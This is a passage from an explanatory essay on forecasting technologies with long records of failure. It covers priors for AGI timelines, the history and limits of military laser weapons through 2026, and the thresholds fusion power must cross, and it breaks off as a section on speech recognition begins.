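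The forecast rose to 15% when it was based on increases in the computing power used for the largest AI system, because computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it. Part of that rise came from giving substantial weight to a later starting date. Davidson's framework ignores failures before serious work began, on the grounds that they are almost uninformative. People have arguably wanted to automate their work since 5000 BC, and counting every year since then as a full trial would cut the calendar-year forecast from 4% to 0.2%. If years with little technological progress count for less, it falls only to about 3%.

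### Objections to these priors

A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a guide to Davidson's method, objected that the "first trial" of AGI is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. The objection is fair if the 1/300 probability assigned to that trial is supposed to describe something that happened in 1956. It is weaker if 1/300 is only shorthand for a 25% chance of success within a century, though the 25% would also need justifying.

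Davidson's basic model also makes the first year of research the most likely one for success, which is wrong for any technology that needs several inventions. In a version where researchers must complete several steps in order, the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly falls. Early failures then provide almost no evidence, because nobody could have succeeded yet. Davidson found that after about fifty years the two versions agreed to within a factor of two, if both started with the same chance of success within a century. This agreement assumes that the forecaster doesn't know how many steps remain. If the forecaster knows that three are unfinished, success in the next few years is less likely than either version implies.

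Combining the different versions also hides a lot of uncertainty. Davidson's overall estimate was 8%, but inputs that seemed reasonable gave results from 1% to 18%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI might care more about the 18% than the 8%, especially if preparing takes few resources and being unprepared would do great harm.

The framework's most serious limitation, which Davidson accepted deliberately, is that it leaves out all evidence about how close researchers are to success. The 2021 figures therefore ignore what AI systems could already do. Two fields with the same number of failed trials and the same first-trial probability get the same forecast, even if one has only drawings and the other has a working prototype. Davidson intended this forecast as a starting point, to be revised as soon as a forecaster looks at the technology itself.

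## Do laser weapons work after sixty years of promises?

Laser weapons can now shoot down small drones a few kilometres away in clear weather, and soldiers have done this in combat. They still can't destroy nuclear missiles from thousands of kilometres away, as the US government wanted in the 1980s. Lasers have a long record of failure at both tasks, but the obstacles that stopped each generation give a forecaster good reason to treat the two tasks differently.

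A high-energy laser destroys its target by heating it. The operator holds the beam on one spot, usually for several seconds, until the target's skin melts or its structure fails. The weapon needs no ammunition, so it can keep firing as long as it has power and cooling. *The new laser weapons* (Karr and Trebes, 2024) describes how the US military spent many billions of dollars on laser weapons over six decades, while people who made guns and missiles joked that lasers were "the weapons of tomorrow, and always will be".

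### Chemical lasers and missile defence

The US military was already shooting down drones with lasers in tests in 1973, according to Laser Wars' *The US Military Wants to Demonstrate Battle-Ready Laser Weapons in 2 Years*. In 1983, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars". Its laser developers hoped to destroy intercontinental missiles in their boost phase, while the rocket engines were still burning.

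The main candidates were chemical lasers, which get their energy from reactions between gases. Engineers could in principle make them more powerful by using more gas, but struggled to combine high power with a tightly focused beam in a machine that an army could use. The lasers were heavy, took up large facilities and used hazardous materials.

Distance made the task much harder, because a laser beam spreads as it travels. Karr and Trebes judge a laser weapon by how much of its power lands within a circle on the target. The diameter of that circle is:

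3 × wavelength × range ÷ width of the aperture

The aperture is the opening through which the beam leaves the weapon. With an aperture of half a metre and a wavelength of 1 micrometre, which is common today, the beam covers a circle 12 cm wide at a range of 20 km. At 2,000 km the circle would be 12 metres wide, with the same power spread over 10,000 times the area. Shrinking it back to 12 cm would take an aperture 50 metres wide.

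In 1987, a study group reported to the American Physical Society that directed-energy weapons (mainly lasers and particle beams) fell short of what boost-phase missile defence required. The group saw no realistic prospect of closing the gap in the foreseeable future. That forecast has held up for 39 years, but it covered only boost-phase defence, so it does not rule out lasers becoming useful against closer and softer targets.

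In the 1990s and 2000s, the Pentagon tried a less ambitious version, a megawatt-class chemical laser on a Boeing 747 that would shoot down shorter-range ballistic missiles. The laser reached a destructive level of power. But according to GAO's *Directed Energy Weapons* (2023), a review by the US Congress's auditors, it needed hazardous chemicals, heavy equipment and 15 to 18 operators. Karr and Trebes write that the Pentagon cancelled it after finding its military role highly questionable. In Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?*, Yehoshua Kalisky, a researcher at Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, instead blames the budget for the end of America's megawatt chemical lasers. Both explanations could be true, since it is hard to justify paying for a weapon with a doubtful role.

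Ellen Pawlikowski, a retired general who once managed the 747 project, later said that laser developers had "a reputation of overpromising and underdelivering".

Some of the research proved useful outside weapons. Excimer lasers, which produce ultraviolet light, never became weapons, but Karr and Trebes say early investment in them helped create the main ultraviolet light source for making computer chips.

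### What changed after the chemical lasers

Modern laser weapons run on electricity. Small chips called laser diodes can turn more than half of the electrical power they receive into light. This light spreads too widely to destroy anything far away, so engineers use it to energise, or "pump", another material that emits a much narrower beam.

One such material is crystal. In 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began investing in a laser that passes its beam through thin crystal sheets cooled by liquid flowing between them. By 2015 the contractor, General Atomics, had reached about 100 kW, then a record for an electrically pumped laser.

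The other material is glass fibre, which the commercial laser industry developed in the 2000s. Factories use fibre lasers of more than 20 kW to process materials, but most of that power can't be focused on a small, distant spot. A different kind, the single-mode fibre laser, has a nearly ideal beam but produces only a kilowatt or somewhat more, so a weapon has to combine many of them.

Engineers combine the beams from fibre lasers in two ways. In spectral combining, each fibre produces a slightly different wavelength, and a pair of gratings bends the beams onto the same path, like a prism in reverse. In coherent combining, all the fibres produce the same wavelength, and electronics constantly adjust them to keep their light waves in step. By 2022 three companies had built 300 kW lasers for the Pentagon, one using spectral combining, one using coherent combining and one using crystal sheets.

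These lasers are also easier to use. GAO found that a single person can operate a modern solid-state system.

The targets also changed. Cheap drones have made it very expensive to rely on missiles for air defence. Laser Wars' *The Pentagon Wants to Field Laser Weapons at Scale Within 3 Years* puts the price of an Iranian Shahed attack drone at $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot interceptor cost about $4.1 million in 2023, according to GAO, so a defender who fires one Patriot at each Shahed spends 80 to 200 times as much as the attacker. Officials told GAO that a laser shot costs $1 to $10.

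Drones are also much easier targets than nuclear missiles. Many are slow, have plastic shells and come within a few kilometres of the defender. Laser weapons improved a great deal after the 1980s, but the military also gave them an easier task. A forecaster who said in 1985 that lasers wouldn't stop a nuclear attack has been right so far, but one who said they would never shoot down anything in a war was wrong.

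### How much energy it takes to melt a hole

Karr and Trebes estimate the energy needed to destroy a missile or drone with an aluminium shell at a range of 20 km. The steps are:

1. The circle on the target is 12 cm wide, so its area is about 113 square centimetres.
2. If the shell is 1 cm thick, the laser must melt 113 cubic centimetres of aluminium.
3. Melting aluminium takes about 2.8 kJ per cubic centimetre, or 316 kJ in total.
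4. Doubling this allows for reflection, the angle of the target, heat spreading through the metal and losses in the air.

The calculation gives about 630 kJ, while Karr and Trebes give about 550 kJ, so it is only a rough guide. The assumed thickness matters more than this difference, because a shell 3 mm thick would need less than a third of the energy.

A 300 kW laser produces 630 kJ in 2.1 seconds, and Karr and Trebes give about 2.5 seconds. Plastic takes only a quarter as much energy to melt, so the laser would need less than a second against a plastic drone. The weapon would also need a few seconds to turn towards the target and start tracking it.

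Weaker lasers have to work at shorter ranges. General James Mingus, the Army's second-highest officer, said in 2024 that burning through a quarter-inch steel plate takes at least 4 kW per square centimetre, and asked whether a 50 kW laser could manage that at 10 km (Breaking Defense, *Army soldiers not impressed with Strykers outfitted with 50-kilowatt lasers*). With a half-metre aperture, Karr and Trebes's formula gives a circle 6 cm wide at that distance. The best lasers put about two-thirds of their power into the circle, so a 50 kW laser would average 1.2 kW per square centimetre there. The average would reach 4 kW at a little over 5 km, ignoring any dust in the air. Most drones are much softer than steel, but the same calculation helps to explain why laser weapons have such short ranges.

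More powerful lasers produce more waste heat, which the cooling system has to remove. Kalisky told Globes that these lasers turn only about 30% of their energy into light. At that rate, a 50 kW laser produces about 117 kW of heat, and a 300 kW laser produces 700 kW.

### Weapons that passed their tests and then failed

The US Army mounted a 50 kW laser on a Stryker armoured vehicle to protect moving troops. Heat was one of the laser's problems. Around 2021, the Army reported a successful evaluation and planned to base a permanent programme on the prototypes, according to its *Army to field laser-equipped Stryker prototypes in FY 2022*.

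The Army delivered the first four to a unit in September 2023, a year after the end of that fiscal year. In January 2024 they received an urgent release for use, and the next month they went overseas. They were back in the United States by November. In June 2025 the Army disarmed all four and sent one to a training facility. This chronology comes from *Directed Energy Maneuver-Short Range Air Defense (DE M-SHORAD)*, a report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E).

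The soldiers who tried the vehicles in the Middle East were unimpressed. Doug Bush, then the Army's head of acquisition, told senators that results in the field had differed greatly from those in laboratories and on test ranges. He said the heat, the amount of electronics, and wear and tear made it hard to fit so much power into a vehicle that "has to move around constantly". Bush added that 20 kW lasers were proving successful at some fixed sites, as Breaking Defense reported; these less powerful weapons did better because their task was easier.

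Lasers are also delicate. A speck of dirt on a lens absorbs heat when the weapon fires and can damage the glass, so technicians repair some components in clean rooms, which are rarely available on battlefields.

Other US programmes also stopped short of regular service, according to Laser Wars. Meta-Defense's *The US Army suspends the IFPC-HEL system* (2026) reports the same for the aircraft laser.

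| Weapon | What happened |
|---|---|
| Army's 300 kW IFPC-HEL | Became a single test system instead of a permanent programme |
| Navy's 60 kW HELIOS | Hit drone targets from a destroyer, but the 2027 budget request contained little beyond upkeep |
| Marine Corps's CLaWS | The Marines returned all five to Boeing |
| Air Force's HELWS | The Air Force dropped it after years of testing |
| Air Force's SHiELD, for aircraft | Ended with no further tests planned |

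The record is slightly better than this list suggests. In July 2026, the Air Force disclosed that it had deployed several CLaWS units in Europe (Keller, 2026, *US Military Awards First-Ever Laser Weapon Production Contract*). But several prototypes shot down drones in demonstrations and never advanced beyond that stage, so another successful demonstration should change a forecast only slightly.

Laser Wars blames a problem that GAO identified in 2023, when the Pentagon was spending about $1 billion a year on directed-energy weapons. Research teams were building prototypes without a firm agreement on who would develop, buy and maintain them afterwards. The Navy had no documented agreements for the projects GAO examined, and the Air Force had not consistently looked for partners. By October 2025, GAO was satisfied with the Air Force's response, but its recommendations to the Navy were still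 open.

The Army dropped the Stryker laser and cut back the 300 kW one even though GAO found that it had a detailed plan, so poor planning can't be the whole explanation. The Stryker laser failed because soldiers couldn't rely on it in the field. It is unclear why the Army cut back the 300 kW laser, according to Military Times' *The US Army is already ditching its most powerful laser weapon yet* (2026).

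### Israel's lasers from 2024 to 2026

Israel has the best-known combat record. In autumn 2024, its forces used lasers to shoot down about 40 drones launched by the Lebanese group Hezbollah, according to The Jerusalem Post. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD, Israeli Air Force, and Rafael Reveal* (2025) refers only to "scores" of threats. It attributes the interceptions to prototypes less powerful than Iron Beam, the 100 kW system Israel was developing to complement its Iron Dome missiles.

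Israel's Defense Ministry declared the Iron Beam laser operational in September 2025 and said batteries would be deployed across the country within months. The ministry's *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025) announced the first delivery on 28 December.

Israel's forces hardly used their lasers in the war with Iran and Hezbollah in early 2026. Dozens of drones crossed the northern border, and soldiers shot some of them down from helicopters or with assault rifles, Globes reported on 11 March. A forged video on social media showed a laser destroying salvo after salvo of missiles, though Iron Beam isn't designed to stop ballistic missiles and its beam isn't visible from a distance. The military confirmed that other viral footage did not show Iron Beam in use, according to Laser Wars. Forecasters should therefore give wartime videos very little weight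 until someone can establish where they came from.

On 1 May, the air force said that it would need 14 batteries to have a significant impact. This may explain why Iron Beam didn't change the course of the war, but not why one battery couldn't have protected one town. A simpler explanation may be that the system wasn't ready. *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* (Zomer, 2026) reports that in August a senior defence official said the military had received only one system, which was still not operational. Officials at Rafael, the manufacturer, said that it still needed adjustments. Earlier in the year, Rafael's chairman had expected the remaining work to take several days.

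Money may also have held the system back. A shot may cost only a few shekels, but each system costs tens of millions, and protecting the northern border would cost billions. Zomer reported that the ministry had not ordered any more units, although Globes had described a deal worth 2 billion shekels in late 2024 to expand production and buy systems. It is unclear how the two reports fit together.

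The news since then has been more positive. Israel tested Iron Beam together with Iron Dome in the summer (Greenberg, 2026, *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses*). On 10 November, The Jerusalem Post wrote that Israel was making strong progress in building more systems, and its sources expected lasers to be better integrated into the country's defences by the end of 2026. Given the two earlier announcements, this news should only modestly raise the estimated chance that lasers will be used regularly in the next war. A count of working batteries, or of drones shot down, would be much stronger evidence.

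### The United States and Ukraine in 2026

The US military began sending 20 kW lasers overseas in 2022, but some of the best-documented cases of their use come from the Mexican border. The first two, in early 2026, were mistakes. The border agency used a borrowed military laser to shoot down an object near El Paso, and a few weeks later troops shot down one of the agency's own drones. *Army awards AeroVironment nearly $500M contract for laser weapons* (Lawrence, 2026) attributes the incidents to poor coordination. The operators misjudged their targets, but the laser worked both times outside a test range.

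In late August, troops used a vehicle-mounted laser to shoot down three drones that officials believed were linked to drug cartels, according to *Army lasers blast drones, proving directed-energy weapons are future* (Lopez, 2026). An Army general's statement about the operation referred to "hostile surveillance", so these were probably easier targets than a large group of attacking drones.

A week later, the Army announced a $464.8 million contract for the latest model, a 30 kW laser called LOCUST X3. The manufacturer, AeroVironment, called the deal the first production contract for directed-energy weapons in US history. Keller reports that it covers 26 lasers over five years, which works out to about $17.9 million each.

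Whether the laser is good value depends on the alternative. Leaving aside running costs, one laser costs as much as four or five Patriot missiles, so it could pay for itself in one night if it replaced them. But if the alternative were a $20,000 interceptor drone (an invented price), the same money would buy about 900 drones. Ukraine and other countries already use interceptor drones, so the alternatives to lasers are getting cheaper too.

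The requirements also show that the weapon's rate of fire is limited, although officials often say that lasers have an unlimited supply of shots. In Keller's account, the Army requires the new laser to manage 30 one-second shots in a minute against a dense group of drones, six nine-second shots against a sparser group, or three 17-second shots against hard targets. It must run at full power for one minute and may then take up to four minutes to recharge. A laser that only just met these requirements could shoot down about six drones every five minutes if each took nine seconds to destroy.

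The first LOCUST X3 is due between July and September 2027. *US Army targets 2028 for first high-energy laser counter-drone weapons* (Bernstein, 2026) reports that General Guy Yelverton, who runs the programme, hopes to give it to soldiers that winter, or by spring 2028 at the latest. The programme's chief engineer said that new counter-drone weapons tend to be deployed as soon as they are built, so soldiers might use the laser before it is officially ready. The Army has also tried to correct the Stryker's faults. The new laser isn't tied to one vehicle, and soldiers should be able to replace broken parts themselves. These changes are better reasons for optimism than the eight drones a prototype shot down in an October demonstration.

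In the most recent combat claim, an adviser to the Ukrainian president's office said on 25 November that a Ukrainian laser called Blysk had shot down a jet-powered Russian attack drone for the first time. Cook (2026), in *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*, reports that a representative of the manufacturer gave a maximum range of 1 km. If the claim is true, this was a harder test than the slow drones at the Mexican border, because there is less time to find a fast drone and hold a beam on it. But the claim rests on the word of an official from a country at war. INSS's *A Breakthrough for Air Defense?* repeats the same official's account, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

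### Which of the four events have happened?

The table gives the most reasonable reading of the two main records at the start of December 2026.

| Event | Israel | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Yes | Yes, since 1973 |
| Official declaration | Yes, in September 2025, but the first Iron Beam was still not operational in August 2026 | Not yet for the new production laser, which the Army expects to be ready by early 2028 |
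| Routine use | Smaller lasers came close in autumn 2024, but lasers played little part in early 2026 | Close at a few fixed sites and on the Mexican border, with very small numbers |
| Effect on a large scale | No | No |

Israel announced sooner that its laser worked, but American soldiers had more lasers in 2026. Neither country has shown that its forces regularly choose a laser when they could use a missile or a gun. The American contract will supply 26 lasers in five years, which is enough to equip a few units but too few to change how the Army defends itself against drones.

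These judgements apply to light, fairly slow drones. AeroVironment says its laser can reach them at several kilometres, while Iron Beam's planned range is about 10 km. Israel also intends Iron Beam to stop rockets and mortar shells, but according to Globes it was limited to drones in March. Large groups of drones are still a problem, because a laser can heat only one target at a time.

Fog, cloud and dust all weaken a laser beam. Karr and Trebes rightly object that bad weather can also impair the sensors that guns and missiles use to find and track targets, but cloud can stop a beam and doesn't stop a missile in flight. An army with only lasers would be badly exposed on a foggy day, so armies still have to pay for missiles or guns as well, which reduces the savings from cheap laser shots.

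Lasers that can stop ballistic missiles are much further off. Some of The Jerusalem Post's sources expect them to take another five to ten years, or longer. The drones that lasers have shot down since 2024 are weak evidence about this timing, because destroying a plastic drone at 2 km doesn't require a beam to stay small and powerful enough over hundreds or thousands of kilometres.

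## Has fusion power crossed a threshold that matters?

Fusion power has crossed one important scientific threshold, but no fusion machine has yet produced more electricity than it used. In December 2022, a US government laboratory got more energy out of a fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the target. A power plant would also have to keep working day after day, produce more electricity than its own equipment uses, and sell the surplus at a price buyers would pay.

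Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei into heavier ones. Most projects use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and heat them until they become a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Magnetic fusion machines hold the plasma in place with magnetic fields. The most developed type is the doughnut-shaped tokamak. Laser fusion instead crushes a tiny capsule of fuel so quickly that some of the fuel fuses before it flies apart.

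### From scientific gain to affordable electricity

The first threshold is a scientific gain above 1:

scientific gain = fusion energy released ÷ energy delivered to the plasma or target

This leaves out the electricity the machine wastes before any energy reaches the fuel. Wall-plug gain includes it by dividing the fusion energy by all the electricity used to heat and control the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, call a wall-plug gain of 1 the "Kitty Hawk moment" for fusion, after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flight.

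Even a wall-plug gain of 1 isn't enough for a power plant, because turbines turn only about 40% of heat into electricity. Suppose a magnetic plant uses 100 MW of electricity, 70 MW of which reaches the plasma as heat. With a scientific gain of 10, fusion adds 700 MW. The turbines turn the total of 770 MW into 308 MW of electricity, which leaves 208 MW for the grid after the plant has supplied itself. The ratio of 208 to 100, or about 2.1, is the engineering gain:

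engineering gain = turbine efficiency × heating efficiency × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

A plant produces net electricity when this number is above zero. At these efficiencies, a magnetic plant would need a scientific gain of about 2.6. A laser plant would need 24, because Wurzel and Hsu expect only about 10% of its electricity to reach the target as laser light. For practical power, they suggest a scientific gain of at least 20 for magnetic fusion and 100 for lasers. The plant would then use about a quarter of its electricity to run itself.

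A commercial fusion plant would have to combine high gain with long operation. In February 2025 the French tokamak WEST held a plasma for about 22 minutes, but without the tritium needed to produce large amounts of fusion power. A commercial plant would also have to make its own tritium from lithium, because the natural supply is tiny.

The last threshold is cost, which depends heavily on reliability. In a made-up example, a 400 MW plant costs $400 million a year, including loan repayments. If it runs 90% of the time, its electricity costs about $127 per megawatt-hour. If repairs keep it shut half the time, the cost rises to $228. A buyer who can get reliable power elsewhere for $100 wouldn't buy from this plant in either case.

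### What the National Ignition Facility achieved

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that compress the fuel capsule inside. Its main purpose is to help the US government maintain nuclear weapons without explosive tests. The lasers use about 300 megajoules (MJ) of electricity per shot, according to *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal* (Thomas, 2022).

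The table compares the first shot to exceed a scientific gain of 1 with the record shot of April 2025, which the laboratory that runs NIF describes in LLNL (2026). The comparison assumes that the lasers used the same amount of electricity for both shots.

| | December 2022 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Laser energy delivered | 2.05 MJ | 2.08 MJ |
| Fusion energy released | 3.15 MJ | 8.6 MJ |
| Scientific gain | 1.5 | 4.1 |
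| Wall-plug gain | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Electricity that turbines could have recovered | 2 MJ | 4 MJ |

So NIF's best shot could have returned about 4 MJ of the 300 MJ the lasers used. To break even on electricity, NIF would have to release about 750 MJ per shot, or 87 times its record.

That comparison is a little harsh, since NIF uses 1980s laser technology and was not designed to save electricity. With a 10% efficient laser, the record shot would have used about 21 MJ and returned 4 MJ. Better lasers would therefore close most, but not all, of the gap.

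Laser fusion is also a long way from continuous operation. According to OKDiario, NIF had achieved ignition (a scientific gain above 1) for the tenth time by 1 October 2025. A future plant that released 250 MJ per shot, with a gain of 100 and a 10% efficient laser, would have about 76 MJ of electricity to sell from each shot. To supply a modest 76 MW, it would need one successful shot every second, or 86,400 a day.

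NIF's next improvement will not close these gaps. Its operators have lowered the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ while they refurbish worn optical equipment. They plan to raise it to 2.6 MJ afterwards, which could allow fusion yields above 30 MJ. NNSA (2026), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced in April that it had approved the upgrade. But 30 MJ is only a tenth of the electricity each shot uses now.

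The 2022 result proved some sceptics wrong. NIF began operating in 2009, and in 2015 a government review concluded that it was unclear whether the facility could ever achieve ignition. After it succeeded, laboratory director Kim Budil said a laser power plant might need "a few decades" of research, compared with the five or six decades people used to predict. That is a much shorter wait, but it still puts a laser power plant well beyond the 2030s.

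Magnetic fusion needs less gain to produce electricity, but it has not reached a scientific gain of 1. In 2023 the Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England, released 69 MJ in one experiment, eight times NIF's record. The plasma needed so much heating that the experiment's scientific gain was only 0.37, according to *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025). JET set the tokamak record for gain in 1997, though its later experiments were not designed to beat it.

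### Is fusion still thirty years away?

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, tested the old joke that fusion is always decades away by collecting 45 published statements from 1986 to 2022. They separated predicted waits for a first plant that supplies the grid from those for a commercial plant, and fitted straight and curved lines to each group. The waits below come from the curved line for a first plant. Adding each wait to its year gives the average date people expected at the time.

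| Year | Fitted wait | Implied date of first plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 years | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 years | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 years | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 years | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that progress towards fusion is accelerating, but the table shows only that the expected date has stopped moving further away. It moved back by almost thirty years between 1992 and 2012, then stayed the same over the next ten years. This is an improvement, but people can agree on a date for a decade and still be wrong.

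The straight lines slope towards shorter waits, by 2.5 years per decade for a first plant and 4.3 for a commercial one. (The article's text swaps the two figures.) But neither trend is statistically significant. If there were no real trend, slopes at least this steep would turn up about 21% of the time for a first plant and 17% for a commercial one.

The curves fit better, and chance alone would produce a fit as good as the one for a first plant only about 2% of the time. However, only one statement about a first plant dates from before 2000, so the figure of 19.3 years for 1992 depends heavily on that one remark, made in 1989. The curve also gives absurd results outside the period of the data, putting the first plant zero years away in about 1981 and again in about 2031.

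Many of the statements aren't really forecasts. About a dozen, nearly all in the commercial group, repeat some version of the "always 30 years away" joke. Takeda and colleagues counted a book that aimed "to dispel the notion that fusion is always 50 years away" as a forecast of 50 years. They argue that authors choose which joke to repeat, so the number reflects their mood. That may be true, but an author's mood is poor evidence about when a plant will open.

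The first-plant group has different problems. Two editions of the same book, from 2005 and 2012, count as separate statements that a plant could supply the grid "within 30 years". A 2022 article says most companies don't expect fusion to power any grid until the 2030s "at the earliest", and this counts as a forecast of eight years although it gives only the earliest date.

The shorter predicted waits show that people have become more optimistic. Testing whether they have also become more accurate requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, and few of the 45 forecasts have come due. The 1989 remark put a first plant 10 or 20 years away, so it has clearly failed. A 2016 article said commercial fusion electricity was probably 10 years away, and nobody is selling any at the end of 2026.

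### Did fusion fail because nobody paid for it?

In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, the fusion researcher Paz-Soldan argues that fusion kept missing its dates because it was underfunded for much of its history. Funding rose during the 1970s energy crisis and collapsed after energy prices fell in the late 1980s, and the US programme then stagnated for twenty years.

The best evidence for this defence is a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976. It set out five funding paths for magnetic fusion. The most expensive was meant to produce a demonstration power plant in 1990, and the next three in 1993, 1998 and 2005. For the cheapest path, which kept funding roughly level, the planners gave no date and warned that practical fusion might never arrive. Congress increased spending for a few years and then cut it, from about $470 million in 1984 to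 about $230 million in 1997, before adjusting for inflation. In real terms, the country ended up spending less than even the cheapest path called for.

We therefore can't fairly count the 1990 prediction as a failure or a success. The planners made it on the condition that the government paid for a much larger programme, which it never did. They may have badly underestimated the physics problems, but we can't tell without that funding having been provided.

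Anyone who gives the public an unconditional date for fusion power also has to forecast its funding. Suppose fusion has a 60% chance of success by a certain date with generous funding and a 5% chance without it. If the chance of generous funding is 10%, the overall chance of success is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 10.5%. A researcher who quotes the 60% figure without mentioning the funding condition may be right about the engineering and still mislead a government planning its electricity supply.

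Well-funded projects have also run late. NIF's cost rose from an expected $1 billion to about $3.5 billion, and it took 13 years of operation to reach ignition. ITER, a giant tokamak that governments are building together in France, was originally due to produce its first plasma in 2016. A schedule published in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium to 2039. ITER has had political and manufacturing problems as well as technical ones, but a shortage of money can't explain most of such a long delay.

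The funding defence will soon face a better test. Private investors had put roughly $7 billion into fusion by 2024, according to a chart in Paz-Soldan's article. If money was the main obstacle, the companies that received it should start reaching their targets.

### Fusion companies and their dates in 2026

The best-known target dates for fusion power have slipped so far. The American company Helion says it is building the first commercial fusion plant, and Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building a tokamak called SPARC.

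| Machine | Earlier target | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Helion's Polaris prototype | Net electricity as soon as 2024 | Missed, and the goal is now only to demonstrate some electricity from fusion |
| Helion's Orion plant | Electricity for Microsoft in 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, with full power no earlier than 2029 or 2030 |
| Commonwealth's SPARC | Net fusion energy in 2025 | Not yet running in August, with a start due "in coming months" |
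| ITER | First plasma in 2016 | Research due to start in 2034 |

The Helion entries come from *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026). Helion's contract with Microsoft requires Orion to connect to the grid and begin operations by the end of 2028. It is unclear whether Orion must supply electricity by then. A plant can connect to the grid and draw more power than it supplies, so Helion might meet the contract without crossing the net electricity threshold.

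Helion's design depends on recovering most of the energy it puts into the plasma. Wurzel and Hsu show that a machine could produce net electricity with a scientific gain of only 0.5 if it delivered 90% of its electricity to the plasma and recovered 95% of what came out. The engineering gain would be 0.95 × 0.9 × 1.5 − 1, or about 0.28. If both efficiencies were 80%, the engineering gain would be −0.04, and the plant would lose power.

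Two physicists doubt that the approach can succeed. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses, and told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed "wrong by orders of magnitude". Karl Lackner questioned whether the fuel ions could stay much hotter than the electrons around them, as Helion's design requires. Helion replies that it can recover energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and before the ions cool. Measurements from Polaris could settle much of this dispute, but Helion publishes less about its research than its competitors do.

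Investors remain enthusiastic. Helion's latest funding round reached $500 million in September, despite doubts about its Microsoft date (Stiffler, 2026, *Helion funding round grows to $500M*). Washington State has granted Orion two licences covering radioactive materials and emissions (Łysoń, 2026, *Fuzja jądrowa to już nie przyszłość. Energia gwiazd dostała pozwolenia i działkę*). The licences remove a possible cause of delay, but they don't show whether the machine will produce net power.

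Commonwealth has a stronger technical case. Shankland (2026), the company's own head of content, says in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* that SPARC's design allows for a scientific gain above 10, so it could fall well short and still exceed 1. The company's chief scientist recalls that outside physicists mainly doubted whether it could build the powerful superconducting magnets. The company has since tested 13 of the main magnets, with consistent results. The result that matters will come after the first plasma, because the tokamak will start with simple, low-power plasmas and work up to net fusion energy.

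In July the company raised another $1 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *Fusion’s best-funded bet raised another $1bn*. It has also applied to connect a power plant to the grid in the 2030s, August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?*. Google agreed in 2025 to buy 200 MW from that plant, half its planned output. Such a contract shows that a customer wants fusion power at the agreed price. It is weaker evidence that the plant will work, because a customer who pays only for electricity delivered loses little if none arrives.

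Smaller announcements need the same care. On 8 October, the Canadian company General Fusion announced a "world first" after heating a plasma past 1 kiloelectronvolt, or about 12 million degrees, according to MindLounge's *Why there's a fusion 'breakthrough' every year, but still no power plant* (2026). Wurzel and Hsu calculate that a deuterium-tritium plasma needs at least 4.3 kiloelectronvolts to sustain itself even under ideal conditions, and most magnetic designs are meant to reach 10 to 20. The company made progress with its own method, but other machines passed that temperature decades ago.

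Forecasts from people with no stake in fusion are much harder to find than company targets. In 2021 the US National Academies proposed starting construction of a pilot plant by 2035 and having it running by 2040, but this was a recommendation rather than a forecast. A forecaster who knew only that researchers had failed to build a plant since 1955 would use the rule for repeated failures described earlier and put the chance of one in the next ten years at about 12%. The recent magnets and funding justify a higher figure, but the missed targets are a good reason not to adopt the companies' own dates.

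### Which result should change the forecast most?

Fusion has crossed only its first threshold, a scientific gain above 1, and only with lasers. The next milestone will probably be the same threshold in a tokamak. If the SPARC tokamak crosses it, forecasts for magnetic fusion should rise only moderately, because many physicists already expect it to succeed. If SPARC runs for several years and fails, forecasts should fall by more than success would have raised them, because the failure would cast doubt on physics that the industry treats as settled.

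A fusion plant that supplied more electricity to the grid than it drew over a whole month, including time shut down for repairs, would justify a much larger update. To supply that surplus, it would need enough gain, efficient equipment and reasonably reliable operation all at once. The grid operator's meters would also record the result, so nobody would have to rely on the developer's definition of "net electricity". The main remaining question would be whether the plant could sell that electricity for less than its rivals.

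## How did speech recognition become useful after decades of disappointment?

Speech recognition became useful one task at a time. In the 1990s, dictation software could already help people who couldn't type. Most other people had little reason to talk to a computer until the 2010s, when neural networks cut the error rate on a standard test of telephone conversation from roughly 20% to 5%. Speech researchers were most pessimistic in 2009, two years before the neural network breakthrough.

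### From ten digits to a thousand words

In 1952, engineers at Bell Laboratories built Audrey, a machine that recognised spoken digits. *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Dag Spicer, Computer History Museum, 2021) puts its accuracy at 90%, while *A brief history of speech recognition* (Soniox, 2026) gives 97–99%. Both describe a machine tuned to one person's voice. In 1967, Science News reported on "promising hardware" from IBM that recognised the words "one" to "nine", a vocabulary no larger than Audrey's fifteen years earlier. Such machines remained laboratory demonstrations.

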